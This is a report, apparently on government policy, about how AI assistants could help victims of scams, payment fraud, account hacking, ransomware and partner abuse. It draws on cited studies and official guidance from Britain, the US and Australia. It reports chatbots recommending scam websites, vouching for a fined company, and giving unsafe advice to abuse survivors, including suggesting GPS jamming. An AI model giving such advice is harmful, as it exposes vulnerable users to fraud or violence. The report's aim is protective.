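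Official-sounding names can mislead a model. *Distinguishing Scams and Fraud with Ensemble Learning* (Chadalavada, Huang and Staddon, 2024) used GPT-4 and Gemini to sort 300 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. Together, the models found 85% of the scams in complaints that named no company, but 73% in those that named one. GPT-4 called one credit repair company reputable although the regulator had fined it for illegal fees and deceptive advertising. Newer models may know more about individual companies, but fraudsters can still use the name of a trustworthy organisation, such as a tax office.

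Assistants that search the open web can also lead people to scams they would not otherwise have encountered. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test by the company Podqi that used shopping questions about 151 brands. Risky websites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Only 9% of the answers containing risky websites warned the shopper away, and 57% recommended the site. An assistant that searches only official pages is much less exposed to this problem.

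### Whether the advice helps people

Most of these tests give the model the text of a message, but many users don't. Digital Trends reports that 57.6% of people who ask ChatGPT about a possible scam describe it in their own words instead of pasting the message or uploading a screenshot. News 5 Cleveland gives a similar figure but includes people who upload an image, so the exact share is unclear. A description can leave out the detail that reveals the scam. Someone who writes "my bank texted me about a payment" has already accepted that the text came from her bank. An assistant should ask how she knows that, but tests that use complete messages can't show whether it would.

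None of these studies measured whether people followed the advice or lost less money because of it, and accuracy is a poor substitute for those measures. Suppose that 50 of the 475 people who get a correct warning in the first example would otherwise have paid. If the warning stops 30 of them, the assistant has protected only 30 of the 475. If five of the 25 people wrongly told "safe" would otherwise have been suspicious but now pay, the net benefit falls to 25 people. Some of the 50 people with genuine messages may also miss a payment or an appointment.

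These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse. The caseworkers in Los Angeles followed about 70% of a chatbot's suggestions whether the chatbot was good or bad, but they had no money at stake and no fraudster urging them to hurry. People in a romance scam may not ask an assistant for advice, or may ask only after they have paid, when they need different advice. A bank or benefits agency could find out more by offering a scam-checking assistant to a random half of its customers, then comparing how much each half lost to fraud and how many genuine messages each half ignored.

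## Advising someone who is being or has been defrauded

Many people ask about a scam only after they have paid. By then, an assistant needs to recognise the fraud and also tell them what to do, in what order, and how quickly.

Suppose the warehouse worker still has £18,000 in savings. At 14:00 a man rings, says he works in her bank's fraud department, and warns her that thieves are emptying her account. At 14:20 she transfers £6,000 to a "safe account" he has set up. At 14:30, with the man still on the line, she types to a government assistant, "My bank got me to move £6,000 to a safe account. When do I get it back?" This is *authorised payment fraud*, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into making the payment. The assistant can say definitely that this is fraud because, as Yurday points out in *APP scam reimbursement*, banks and the police don't ask people to move money to a "safe account".

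### The first hour

She should hang up before doing anything else. She has £12,000 left, and the caller may ask for that next, or for a security code that lets him take it himself. If the assistant opens with three paragraphs on how such scams work, the caller can keep talking to her while she reads.

She should then ring her bank on the number printed on her card, or contact it through its own app. In Britain she can also dial 159, which connects callers to most large banks. If she presses redial or uses a number the man gave her, she may reach him or an accomplice, who will assure her that the money is safe, and she could lose the rest of her savings.

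Once she gets through to her bank, she should report a fraud, give the amount, the time and the account she paid, and ask for a *recall*. Her bank then asks the receiving bank to freeze the money and return what is left. Her bank can also block further payments. A recall is only a request, and it fails if the account is already empty. Suppose £3,000 is left at 14:35 and the fraudster moves out £1,000 every five minutes. A recall at 14:35 could save the £3,000, but one at 14:50 would save nothing.

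She can collect evidence after the phone call, because if she spends half an hour on screenshots first, she may lose the chance of a recall. She should keep the call log, any messages and the payment confirmation, and write down what the man said while she remembers it. If she deletes his messages out of embarrassment, her claim may be harder to prove.

The police report comes after the call to the bank, because reporting a fraud to the police doesn't stop a payment. People in England, Wales and Northern Ireland can use Report Fraud, the national service that replaced Action Fraud, and people in Scotland can call 101.

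A victim's report may still protect somebody else. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes a home buyer in Missouri whose complaint in March 2025 led to a freeze on a fraudulent account. In April, an Oregon city government sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank queried the payment and the sending bank recalled it.

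### How much speed matters

Fast action can stop some stolen money from moving on. A team at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) asks banks to freeze the money before that happens. In 2025 the team acted in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1,164 million at stake, or 58%. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a figure of 61% for payments within the United States, which implies about 52% for payments abroad.

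The bureau tells victims that "time is of the essence", but neither document shows how the success rate falls with each hour of delay. The cases are also unusual, because the average sum at stake was about $298,000 and the team acted on fewer than 1% of the roughly 453,000 complaints about online fraud. The 58% figure therefore can't be used to estimate the warehouse worker's chance of getting £6,000 back.

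The FBI's examples show why acting within hours matters and how much depends on luck. When criminals take over a bank account, they may send 50 or more payments to accounts at several banks at once, and each of those banks then has to act. Two home buyers were luckier in August 2025. They had sent more than $449,000 to a fraudster posing as their lawyers, and their real lawyers had tried the receiving bank without success, but the full amount was still in the account when IC3's team asked for a freeze.

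In *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026) used language models to find and label 13,082 Reddit posts about scams against older people. Of the 4,254 posts that gave an outcome after a loss, only 5.5% reported getting any money back. The share was 11.1% in posts that mentioned a bank or payment company and 2.2% in those that mentioned no institution. By payment method, it was 6.5% for wire transfers, 4.3% for cryptocurrency, 4.0% for gift cards and 3.5% for cash.

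People who get their money back have less reason to post about it, so these rates are probably too low for victims in general. They do fit the view that money is hard to recover when the payment is hard to reverse. Among posts that mentioned a bank and described what happened, the researchers coded 40% as effective intervention, 18% as intervention that came too late, and 42% as a refusal to help.

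### Refunds in Britain and the United States

If a recall fails, the warehouse worker's right to a refund depends on her country. Most British banks have had to refund victims of authorised payment fraud since October 2024. American federal law mainly protects customers against payments that somebody else makes without their permission. It generally doesn't oblige a bank to refund a payment the customer made herself, even if a fraudster deceived her.

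| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for a payment the victim made | Required if the payment qualifies | Generally not required |
| Maximum refund | £85,000, and the bank may deduct up to £100 | No general entitlement |
| What to request from the bank | A recall and a refund | A recall or reversal, with a Hold Harmless Letter |
| Time limit | 13 months from the last payment for a refund; a recall is urgent | A recall is urgent |
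| Where else to report | Report Fraud, or 101 in Scotland | IC3 |

In the Hold Harmless Letter, the victim's bank promises to cover the receiving bank's losses if the recall turns out to be unjustified. The 13-month limit appears on the website of Refund Club, a company that handles refund claims. An assistant should take such a rule from the regulator instead.

If the warehouse worker's claim succeeds, she should get at least £5,900 back whether or not the recall works. According to Refund Club, her bank and the receiving bank split the cost equally. A slow recall therefore costs the banks more than it costs her, whereas an American in her position could lose the whole sum. She would still be without the money while she waits. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35.

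Between October 2024 and March 2026, banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims. An assistant would be wrong to tell a victim that "88% of victims get their money back", because the figure measures money rather than victims and leaves out claims that didn't qualify. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified, so nearly a third fell outside the rules.

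Some of the rejected claims were disputes with a genuine seller. Payments abroad also fall outside the rules. If a victim moves money to her own cryptocurrency account and then sends it to the fraudster, the bank transfer often doesn't qualify either, because she made it to herself. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that an independent review found that such limits and exceptions made outcomes inconsistent. The regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026, so the rules may change again.

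Banks can also refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, which Linklaters' *The PSR's final decision on fighting APP scams has landed* explains as a significant degree of carelessness. They rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, and they can't use this exception against vulnerable customers. An assistant should therefore not tell the warehouse worker that ignoring a warning on the payment screen means she has no claim.

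### Out-of-date and foreign advice

The Payment Systems Regulator (2023) set the maximum refund at £415,000 in its December 2023 policy statement. It then reconsidered the limit, and its *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) records 147 responses, 100 from individual consumers. The final limit was £85,000. Banking Exchange's *UK Mandates Banks to Reimburse Bank Transfer Fraud Victims* attributes the reduction to lobbying by banks and adds that the lower limit still covers more than 99% of claims by number.

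The regulator published both documents, so an assistant restricted to official sources could still retrieve the wrong one. The difference doesn't affect a loss of £6,000. But if the assistant used the wrong document, a man who lost a £120,000 house deposit would expect nearly all of it back, when his bank owes him at most £85,000. He might then commit to another purchase, or fail to ask the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints about banks, whether he can recover more.

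A victim who follows advice meant for another country can lose the entire claim. If the assistant gives the warehouse worker the American rule, that banks needn't refund payments customers made themselves, she may never ask for her £5,900. An American who reads about British refunds could make the opposite mistake and wait for his bank to pay instead of demanding a recall. IC3 accepts complaints from abroad, including 4,106 from the United Kingdom in 2025, but filing one doesn't start a claim with a British bank. The assistant can tell any victim to hang up and ring the bank, but it should find out which country the bank is in before it explains any refund rule.

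People who have moved to another country may need more than to be told where to report a fraud. Zhang, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *International Students and Scams*, surveyed 48 international students in the United States and interviewed nine. Many didn't know whom to contact after a scam. Some avoided reporting losses because they have to show that they can support themselves to keep their visas. The study is small, and the researchers recruited 38 of the 48 on their own campuses, but the fear of losing a visa is understandable, and it could easily be stronger when the assistant is run by the government.

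A similar fear could hurt a victim in Britain. According to Linklaters, customers have to meet certain standards, including agreeing to a police report if the bank asks for one. A customer whose refusal is grossly negligent can lose the refund. An assistant should explain who will see a report, and it shouldn't promise that immigration officials won't see it unless the department has confirmed this.

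### False phone numbers and web addresses

All of this advice depends on the victim reaching her real bank. A language model that writes a phone number from memory can get a digit wrong, and the number will still look plausible. A model that searches the web can copy a number that a fraudster has planted on a page. Podqi's test of risky websites in chatbots' answers covered shops, not bank helplines, so it doesn't show how often an assistant would give a fraud victim a false number. But a victim in a panic is less likely to check a phone number than a shopper is to check a website.

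A government service can fix this easily, because there are few banks and their phone numbers rarely change. Staff can keep a checked list of these numbers, and ordinary software can insert the right one into the reply, so that the model never writes a number itself. The software should also block any phone number or web address that isn't on the list. A department can test this by asking the assistant for every bank's number in many different wordings and comparing the answers with the list.

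### Second frauds and imitation assistants

A few weeks later, the warehouse worker may hear from a "lawyer" who knows she lost £6,000 and offers to recover it for £300. This is a *recovery scam*, a second fraud in which someone offers to recover the lost money in exchange for a fee or personal details. The original fraudster has her number and knows she can be persuaded to pay. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, IC3 received more than 10,500 complaints about such scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. That is about $133,000 per complaint, so the total may include money from the original frauds.

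Complaints to the FBI about fraudsters posing as government officials rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses nearly doubled to $798 million. Some of these fraudsters posed as staff of IC3, the FBI centre that takes victims' reports. The FBI doesn't count fake government AI assistants separately, but they would be a natural next step. A fraudster could put a chat window on a copy of an official website, answer a victim's questions sensibly, and then ask for her bank details to "process the refund".

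A real assistant can make such imitations easier to spot if it follows rules that a fraudster would have to break. It should never contact people first about a refund, never ask for a PIN or security code, and never charge a fee. It should also tell victims that they can claim from their own bank for free. These rules help only people who know them, so the assistant should state them at the end of the first conversation, once the urgent steps are done.

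Calls from staff create a similar problem. If an official rings the warehouse worker to follow up her conversation with the assistant, she gets an unexpected call about her money from a stranger who claims to be from the government. She has just learned not to trust such calls. The official app could show the caller's name and the time of the call in advance, so she could check by opening the app herself.

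### Why plain warnings often fail

Many victims, unlike the warehouse worker in the example, don't ask an honest question, because they still trust the fraudster. Wang and colleagues found resistance or continued involvement in 68.0% of the 3,979 Reddit posts that recorded how an older person reacted. The share was 90.7% for romance scams and 86.3% for investment scams, but only 31.5% where the fraudster posed as an organisation or authority, and 28.2% for phishing and account takeovers. A plain warning therefore has a reasonable chance of working with a victim like the warehouse worker, but a much lower chance with a man who has talked to a romance scammer every day for a year.

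According to *ScamGPT-J* (Tan, See and Kok, 2024), victims form an early belief that the other person is genuine and interpret later events to fit it. They may defend that belief more strongly when somebody contradicts it. The paper notes that even bank employees have failed to talk customers out of paying. An assistant that only labels a conversation "scam" gives the victim no evidence to weigh against months of friendly messages.

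Warnings do sometimes work, though. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams. Of these, 78% didn't know they were being defrauded. The bureau estimates that its warnings saved them $226 million, including $750,000 that one man was about to take out of his pension, but there was no comparison group. Still, a named agent who knows the scheme can probably persuade people who would ignore a general notice. The bureau also referred 38 of the victims to a specialist for suicide intervention, which is a good reason not to break such news by automated message alone.

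Coached victims are even harder to help. Suppose the caller tells the warehouse worker that staff at her branch are in on the theft, so she must say the money is for a new kitchen if anyone asks. She then types, "How do I raise my transfer limit to pay a builder?", and nothing in that message suggests fraud. Wang and colleagues found coaching in only 2% of the Reddit posts, but relatives rarely hear what a fraudster tells a victim to say, so the true share is probably higher.

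If a woman is about to pay someone who says he is a builder, an assistant can ask about her situation instead of the payment, such as whether anyone is on the phone with her now, has told her what to say, or has asked her to keep the payment secret. A well-prepared fraudster will have rehearsed some of these answers with her too, so the assistant should also suggest a step that does little harm if the builder is real, such as ending all calls and ringing the bank on the number on her card before she pays.

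### Simulating the fraudster's next move

*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) describes a system meant to give victims evidence they can check for themselves. A language model reads the conversation and predicts what a scammer would write next. Only the user sees the prediction, along with a score for how likely a scam is. If the other person then writes nearly the same thing, the user has a reason to doubt them. If the other person is a genuine friend, the predicted message should look absurd. The system also has a reasoning model that provides explanations, and a model trained to imitate scammers, for which the researchers built a set of 902 mostly artificial conversations.

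Seventy-eight volunteers took part in a test of the predictions. Each saw eight conversations, four of them scams. The published totals indicate that 36 volunteers saw only the conversations, while 42 also saw the predictions and scores.

| | Without help | With predictions and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scams recognised | 88.2% | 97.0% |
| Genuine conversations recognised | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.6% | 95.2% |

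Nearly all the clear benefit came from one job scam, which only 64% of people recognised without help. After adjustment for age, education and other differences, help raised that share by 23 to 31 percentage points. On the authority, investment and love scams, 94% to 99% were right without help, and the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the method would help with a caller posing as a bank.

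The experiment also tested perfect predictions rather than those a real system would make. The researchers took the scammer's actual next message, had ChatGPT reword it, and set the scores by hand according to whether the conversation was a scam, so the people with help in effect saw the right answer each time. The design also can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the score. None of the volunteers had feelings or money invested in the conversations, so the experiment didn't test the resistance that the system is meant to overcome. Participants under 25 did worse on the job scam and were less likely to find the AI's replies helpful there, but the sample was small, so that result is uncertain.

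A government assistant could use the idea without a special model. It could tell the warehouse worker that the man will probably ask her to stay on the line, keep the payment secret and ignore her bank's warnings. If he does, she will have seen the evidence herself. But the assistant must add that he is a fraudster even if he does none of these things, because a wrong prediction might otherwise reassure her.

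### Linking detection to the response

*An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* describes a Korean system meant to shorten the delay between a victim's report and action by the police and banks. The system's designers consulted 37 people, including police officers, fraud investigators and policy analysts. One agent identifies what stage a fraud has reached and passes the case to one of three others, which handle prevention, emergency response and investigation. If the victim has already paid, the emergency agent summarises their report for the police and picks out details such as account numbers, so that banks can freeze the accounts quickly.

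The researchers tested the system's language models on nine text tasks, using material that included 185,300 scam cases and 2,361 transcripts of emergency calls. Small models they had trained on this material beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 on six of the nine tasks. The best small model scored 0.94 at picking out account numbers, against 0.35 for GPT-4o, where 1 means finding every number with no false matches. But the same model scored 0.51 at summarising emergency calls, against 0.89 for GPT-4o.

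This result is a problem for emergency work, which needs both the right account number and a reliable summary. A wrong number could freeze a stranger's account while the fraudster empties his own. A poor summary might omit that the fraudster is still on the line. The researchers wanted small models because closed police networks can't use commercial ones. A service without that restriction could combine small and commercial models. On questions about police procedure, models that could consult the police manual scored up to 0.88, while the commercial models, without it, scored 0.69 or less. That supports giving an assistant current local rules instead of relying on what it learned in training.

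The tests used written records and older commercial models. They didn't involve people who were being defrauded at the time or measure whether accounts were frozen sooner. The system is a detailed plan for connecting the stages of a response, with evidence that some of its parts work.

### Why relatives struggle to step in

Relatives are often the first to notice a fraud. In the Reddit posts that Wang and colleagues studied, family members spotted the scam in 74.4% of cases, the older person in 14.4%, and a bank or other institution in only 2.3%. Relatives write many of these posts, so the 74.4% figure is probably too high for fraud in general.

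A daughter who realises her father is being scammed usually can't block his payments without his consent or a legal power such as a power of attorney. When the older person accepted a warning, 33.3% of posts mentioned locking accounts or changing passwords, compared with 8.9% when the older person resisted. In a smaller, hand-labelled sample, the figures were 21.6% and 7.8%, a narrower but still large gap.

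Families who met resistance were more likely to monitor the person's phone or internet use (17.4% against 6.9%) or take over the finances (7.2% against 4.0%). Even that may not work. After one relative took control of the accounts, the scammer coached the victim on how to regain it. Arguments also do lasting damage. Broken family relationships were mentioned in 23.6% of posts about repeated or continuing scams, against 4.3% for single incidents. The posts can't show whether the fraud or the family's response did more of that damage.

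Of the posts that mentioned the police or a government agency and gave an outcome, 63% described a refusal to help. In another 3,933 posts from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum, some people reported that the police treated the payments as a civil dispute because the victim had made them voluntarily.

The researchers recommend that banks accept reports from relatives and review suspicious payments without giving relatives control of the account. This restriction matters because exploitation by carers and relatives was one of the largest categories in the Reddit posts. If a man tells a government assistant that his mother is sending money to a fraudster, it should help him report this to her bank's fraud team and suggest that someone she trusts talk to her calmly. It shouldn't help him log in as her, even if he sounds worried.

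### What an agentic assistant may do

For the warehouse worker, an agentic assistant could start a call to her bank using a number from the checked list, save the times and payment details, and fill in a police report for her to read and send. These steps save minutes and are easy to correct. The assistant must also tell her exactly what has and hasn't been done. It should say "Your report has gone to the police. Your bank doesn't know yet", which will prompt her to ring the bank, rather than "Your case has been reported", which may lead her to think that somebody is already stopping the payment.

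If the banks agreed to a connection, the assistant could also send them an alert requesting an urgent review. Bank staff should still decide whether to freeze an account. Otherwise a malicious user could block a neighbour's access to their wages by falsely reporting fraud.

The assistant should never move a fraud victim's money, even to protect it. It might choose the wrong account, or follow instructions that a fraudster has given the victim. Moving money would also make fraudsters who imitate the assistant more convincing. At present, anyone who offers to move a person's savings to safety is almost certainly a fraudster. People could no longer rely on that rule if a government assistant made the same offer.

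The assistant also should not promise a refund. It can tell her that British banks usually have to refund payments like hers, that her bank will decide, and that she can complain to the ombudsman if it refuses. A promise could harm her if she stopped looking for other help with her rent and the bank then rejected her claim.

### Instructions and escalation together

The usual choice between answering a question and passing the case to staff doesn't suit a fraud in progress. If the assistant only escalates, the warehouse worker would stay on the phone with the fraudster while she waited for an official. With the 25-minute average wait from the earlier example of a busy team of ten officials, she would reach someone at 14:55, five minutes after he had moved the last £1,000.

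If the assistant only gives instructions, the victim may not follow them. The fraudster may talk her out of it, or she may be too frightened to act or unable to speak on the phone. If she does ring the bank, it may refuse to help. A member of staff can notice these problems and stay with her until the bank has taken the case.

The assistant should warn the person and alert staff at the same time. Its first message could be, "This is a scam. Hang up now, then ring the number on your bank card." The alert should give staff the amount, the time of payment and whether the scammer is still on the line. Officials should write the warning in advance, so that the software can show it as soon as it detects a payment to a "safe account", without waiting for the model to compose an answer. GOV.UK Chat, which doesn't give advice, would need a special rule for such cases.

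A false alarm does little harm if the message directs people only to their own bank, so the service can show it often. Staff have limited time, so they should first handle alerts about payments made in the last few hours. Someone who paid three months ago also needs help with a claim, but an official can call them the next day.

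## Advising someone whose account or device has been attacked

A hacked email account can be as urgent as a fraud, and the intruder may still be reading it while the owner tries to secure it. Suppose a friend tells the warehouse worker on Tuesday morning that her email address is sending out strange links. Her bank, phone company and benefits account all use that address to reset passwords. She asks a government assistant, "I think someone's in my email. What do I do?" Even if the assistant gives her only correct steps, following them in the wrong order may leave the intruder in control.

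### Why the email account comes first

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, explains that an intruder who controls someone's email can request password reset links for their other accounts, open them and lock the owner out. If a victim starts by resetting her bank password, the intruder can see the reset link and may use it before she does. Even if she uses it first, he can request another. She should therefore secure her email first, unless money is already leaving her bank account. In that case she should ring her bank at once, since a phone call doesn't depend on her email.

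The steps below follow the order in current guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate. The first step comes from its page on infected devices, *I'm a victim of a malware attack. What should I do?* (2023).

| Step | What can go wrong if she skips it or does it too early |
|---|---|
| Use a device free of malware (malicious software) | Malware records the new password as she types it |
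| Change the email password on the provider's own website or app | A link in a "reset" message may lead to a fake page that steals the new password |
| Remove unfamiliar recovery addresses and phone numbers | The intruder clicks "forgot password" and gets a code on his own phone |
| Sign out all devices | If she does this before changing the password, he signs in again with the old one |
| Turn on two-step login and remove unfamiliar login methods | If his phone is still on the list, he can approve his own login |
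| Delete unfamiliar forwarding rules and automatic replies | He receives copies of her mail, including reset links, without signing in |
| Secure the bank, government and other accounts linked to the email | If she does this earlier, he can intercept the reset links |

Official guides don't all put checking the recovery details before signing the intruder out. The FTC puts signing out first. Either order leaves a short gap, because an intruder who is still signed in can put his phone number back after it is removed, and an intruder who has been signed out can get back in if his number is still listed. The account holder can close the gap by checking the recovery details again at the end.

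In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre's *Recovering hacked accounts* (2025) puts checking for forwarding rules before changing passwords. An intruder who still has the old password could restore a deleted rule, so the account holder should check again after changing the email password. The British and Australian guides both put deleting the rule before resetting other passwords, and that order matters more than whether the account holder deletes the rule before or after changing the email password.

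The guides disagree most about when to check the device. The FTC starts with a virus scan, as does *Recover after being hacked* from myGov, the Australian government's online services portal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's email page leaves the device check until last, for people who don't know how the intruder got in. A full scan can take a long time, and the intruder can use the inbox while it runs. But an expert told RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that changing a password on an infected device is like "changing your locks while the burglars are still in your house".

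Using a second, clean device avoids this choice, but many benefit claimants have only one phone. In that case, the assistant should ask what happened before the trouble began. If the claimant typed her password into a fake website, her phone is probably fine and she can use it to change the password now. If she had just installed an unfamiliar app, she should change the password on a library computer or a device borrowed from someone she trusts, and sign out when she finishes.

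Removing the malware doesn't end the intruder's access. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *The silent heist* (2026), password-stealing malware also takes browser cookies, the small files that can keep a person signed in. An expert in RNZ's report said criminals with an active login token can often get past two-step login. The victim therefore needs to sign the account out on all devices even after a successful clean-up.

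An assistant that writes its answers from retrieved passages could easily combine two official guides and put the steps in an order that neither recommends. A department should choose one sequence, have specialists check it, and use ordinary software to show the steps one at a time. The sequence also needs steps for people who never get their email account back. The NCSC advises them to open a new account and give the new address to their contacts, bank and utility companies. They should tell the bank and the benefits agency first, because the intruder still controls the inbox that receives reset links from both.

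### Cleaning an infected device

Official advice also differs on what to save before wiping a device and what to restore afterwards. *Remove malware from your device*, from the New Zealand government's Own Your Online, recommends disconnecting from the internet and copying important files, such as photos, but not apps, to a clean USB stick. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says it is usually safe to back up a phone's photos, videos, contacts and messages to its cloud service. The strictest advice is in *What to do if your device is infected*, from Britain's Stop! Think Fraud, which advises people to restore a backup only if they are confident they made it before the malware arrived.

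The strict rule gives the best protection against reinfection, but the warehouse worker could lose the only photos of her dismissal letter. A factory reset cannot be undone, so the assistant should ask what she keeps only on that phone before explaining how to reset it. If the photos matter and the backup may be infected, she needs a technician.

The New Zealand guide advises changing passwords only after the device is clean. This protects the new passwords, but the attacker can keep using the old ones until then. A victim who can borrow a clean device should use it to secure their email and bank accounts before cleaning their phone.

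### A small business hit by ransomware

Ransomware is malware that locks files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. If ransomware locks a letting agency's tenant records, for example, the staff should immediately disconnect the affected computers from every network so that it can't spread.

Switching off computers during a ransomware attack erases their working memory, which can contain evidence of how the criminals got in. *I've been hit by ransomware*, by the US cyber security agency CISA, recommends switching off only the devices that staff can't disconnect from the network. It also advises staff to coordinate by phone, because the criminals may be reading their messages and could spread the ransomware further if they learn that someone has noticed the attack. For the same reason, a business owner should write to the assistant on a phone that isn't connected to the office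 network.

CISA's *Ransomware Response Checklist* includes copying the disk and working memory of a sample of affected machines. A letting agency usually can't make these copies itself, but it can photograph the ransom note, write down when each computer failed, and leave the disconnected machines running until a specialist arrives. An assistant that told the owner to restart the computers and run a virus scan could destroy evidence the specialist needs.

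It can be hard to tell whether a backup is clean. Last night's backup is no use if the criminals planted their software three weeks ago, and an owner who plugs the backup drive into an infected computer may lose the backup too. NCSC's *Malware* advises organisations to wipe infected devices, reinstall the operating system, and restore a backup only when they are very confident that both the backup and the device are clean. It also recommends changing passwords, especially administrators' passwords, but only after checking that this won't lock staff out of systems they need for the recovery.

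The legal deadline for reporting a breach applies even if repairs are unfinished. In Britain, an organisation must report a notifiable breach of personal data to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and must give reasons if it is late (NCSC's *Responding to a cyber incident* sets out the rule). The weekend counts, so the agency has until 17:00 on Monday. It can also call Report Fraud, which has a 24-hour line for organisations under attack, according to Warwickshire County Council's *Advice and guidance on how to protect your business*.

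The British government strongly advises against paying a ransom. NCSC's *Ransomware* warns that payment doesn't guarantee access to the files, leaves the organisation's systems infected and makes it more likely to be targeted in future. Even with a working decryption key, restoring from backups may be quicker. Paying may also be illegal if the criminals are under sanctions, and it won't lead the regulator to reduce a penalty, as Security On Screen's *NCSC shares guidance for organisations considering payment in ransomware incidents* explains.

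An assistant can help the agency through the first few minutes, work out the deadline and draft the report. A technical specialist should decide how to preserve the evidence, when to wipe the machines and whether a backup is clean. NCSC Ireland tells small firms to contact an expert before they back up critical data from an infected computer. A lawyer should determine whether the breach must be reported and whether a payment would be lawful.

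### When the intruder is a partner

Suppose the person reading the warehouse worker's email is the man she lives with. This is *technology-facilitated abuse*, in which someone uses phones, accounts, trackers or other devices to watch, harass or control another person. The steps for a hacked account would remove his access, but they could also put her in danger. When she signs out all devices, his phone loses access to her inbox, and he will probably guess why. He may become violent because he is losing control over her. Changing a password, removing spyware or taking out her own phone contract can have the same effect.

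He may also be able to read her conversation with the assistant. Spyware can copy what is on her screen, and if he knows her PIN, he can open the app himself. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations, as the government's planned employment assistant is meant to, could mention the abuse the next time he opens the app. An email confirming that she asked for help would go to the inbox he reads.

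Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, tested how well four chatbots deal with such cases. Two were general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other two, Ruth and Aimee, were assistants for people facing abuse by a partner. Ruth runs on Claude, and Aimee runs on GPT. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth.

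The researchers collected 1,183 questions from earlier studies, Reddit and Quora, and narrowed them to 193 that covered 17 types of abuse. Of these, 54 looked as if they might come from abusers. Two researchers rated answers to the other 139 for accuracy, completeness and safety, using guidance from organisations that support survivors. They rated GPT-4o on all 139 and each of the other models on 43.

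Of the 268 answers assessed, 86% had at least one fault. The share with inaccuracies ranged from 44% for GPT-4o to 62% for Ruth, and the share judged unsafe from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. The specialised assistants did no better overall than the general models, so a department can't assume that a product designed for survivors is safer.

| Fault | Times found |
|---|---|
| No warning against alerting the abuser while collecting evidence | 88 |
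| No warning that changes could make the abuse worse | 80 |
| No advice to stop using the compromised device, account or vehicle and switch to a new one | 50 |
| No mention that some spyware survives a factory reset | 49 |
| No advice to keep the device or account as evidence | 46 |
| Advice to use a VPN (which hides a user's internet address) against spyware, hijacked accounts or harassment | 21 |
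| Advice to secure the home wifi against spyware or an abuser who lives there | 19 |

Two of these recommendations seem to conflict, since a survivor should stop using a compromised phone but may need it as evidence. Prakash and colleagues suggest using a different device for anything private and keeping the old one only to document the abuse, if that is safe. Five answers suggested jamming or faking GPS signals, although jamming is illegal in the United States.

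Official guidance wouldn't prevent all these mistakes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists suspicious pop-up ads among the signs of malware, which is reasonable for a criminal attack. Based on their work with survivors, Prakash and colleagues count pop-ups as a false sign of a partner's spyware. They give more weight to an abuser knowing too much about what someone does on her phone. None of the four models mentioned this sign, though the Australian page includes a similar one. A government assistant therefore needs material written for abuse cases as well as its general pages on malware.

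### Survivors' ratings and the limits of the study

The researchers also asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse to rate answers to 45 of the questions. In most ratings, people were at least somewhat confident that they could follow the advice, from 72% for Ruth to more than 87% for Claude and Aimee. Aimee had the highest average confidence score and seemed the easiest to follow, yet the experts had judged its answers unsafe most often. People's confidence in an answer is therefore poor evidence that it is safe. Ratings also didn't differ significantly between answers the experts considered perfect and the rest, but this comparison is weak because the experts considered only 22 answers perfect.

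In their comments, participants expressed fear 72 times that the advice could provoke the abuser. One explained that getting her own phone contract would be difficult because her spouse paid the bills and would want to know why she needed it. Participants also complained 71 times that answers were overwhelming. Of these complaints, 41 were about Ruth, which adds a standard introduction to every reply. Adding every possible warning would make answers even more overwhelming.

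The experts' standard was strict, and an answer could fail for leaving out one relevant precaution. The two raters' early agreement on accuracy doesn't show that they would recognise the same errors. Before dividing up the work, they compared their ratings of 30 answers and agreed that all 30 were completely accurate, but they later found inaccuracies in at least 44% of each model's answers. Each did, however, review the other's later ratings.

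OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, and the study didn't test models that reason at length before they answer, so some of these results are probably out of date. But models also omitted the warning about violence in HelpBench, which included newer models. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that most models explained how to remove spyware without warning that removing it suddenly could provoke physical violence. One model told someone hiding from an abuser to wear a disguise to a shop, because "abusers rarely go to stores midday".

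The study may even have made the older models look safer than they are in normal use, because the general models were told that the user was a victim of abuse and that her safety came first. The warehouse worker might type only, "How do I stop someone reading my emails?"

### What to ask before giving technical steps

The assistant should ask everyone who reports a hacked account or device, "Could this be someone you know, such as a partner, an ex or a relative?" Most people can answer quickly. Because the assistant asks everyone, the question also reveals little to an abuser who later reads the conversation.

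If she answers "yes" or "maybe", the assistant should ask whether she is in danger now and whether that person could see this phone or conversation. If she is in danger, it should show the emergency number first. If he might see the screen, it should say little more and suggest continuing on a device he has never had access to, such as a library computer. A phone he has lent her is not safe, because he may be able to track it. Restoring everything from her old phone to a new one can bring the spyware back. Encrypted messaging apps won't help much if he can unlock her phone.

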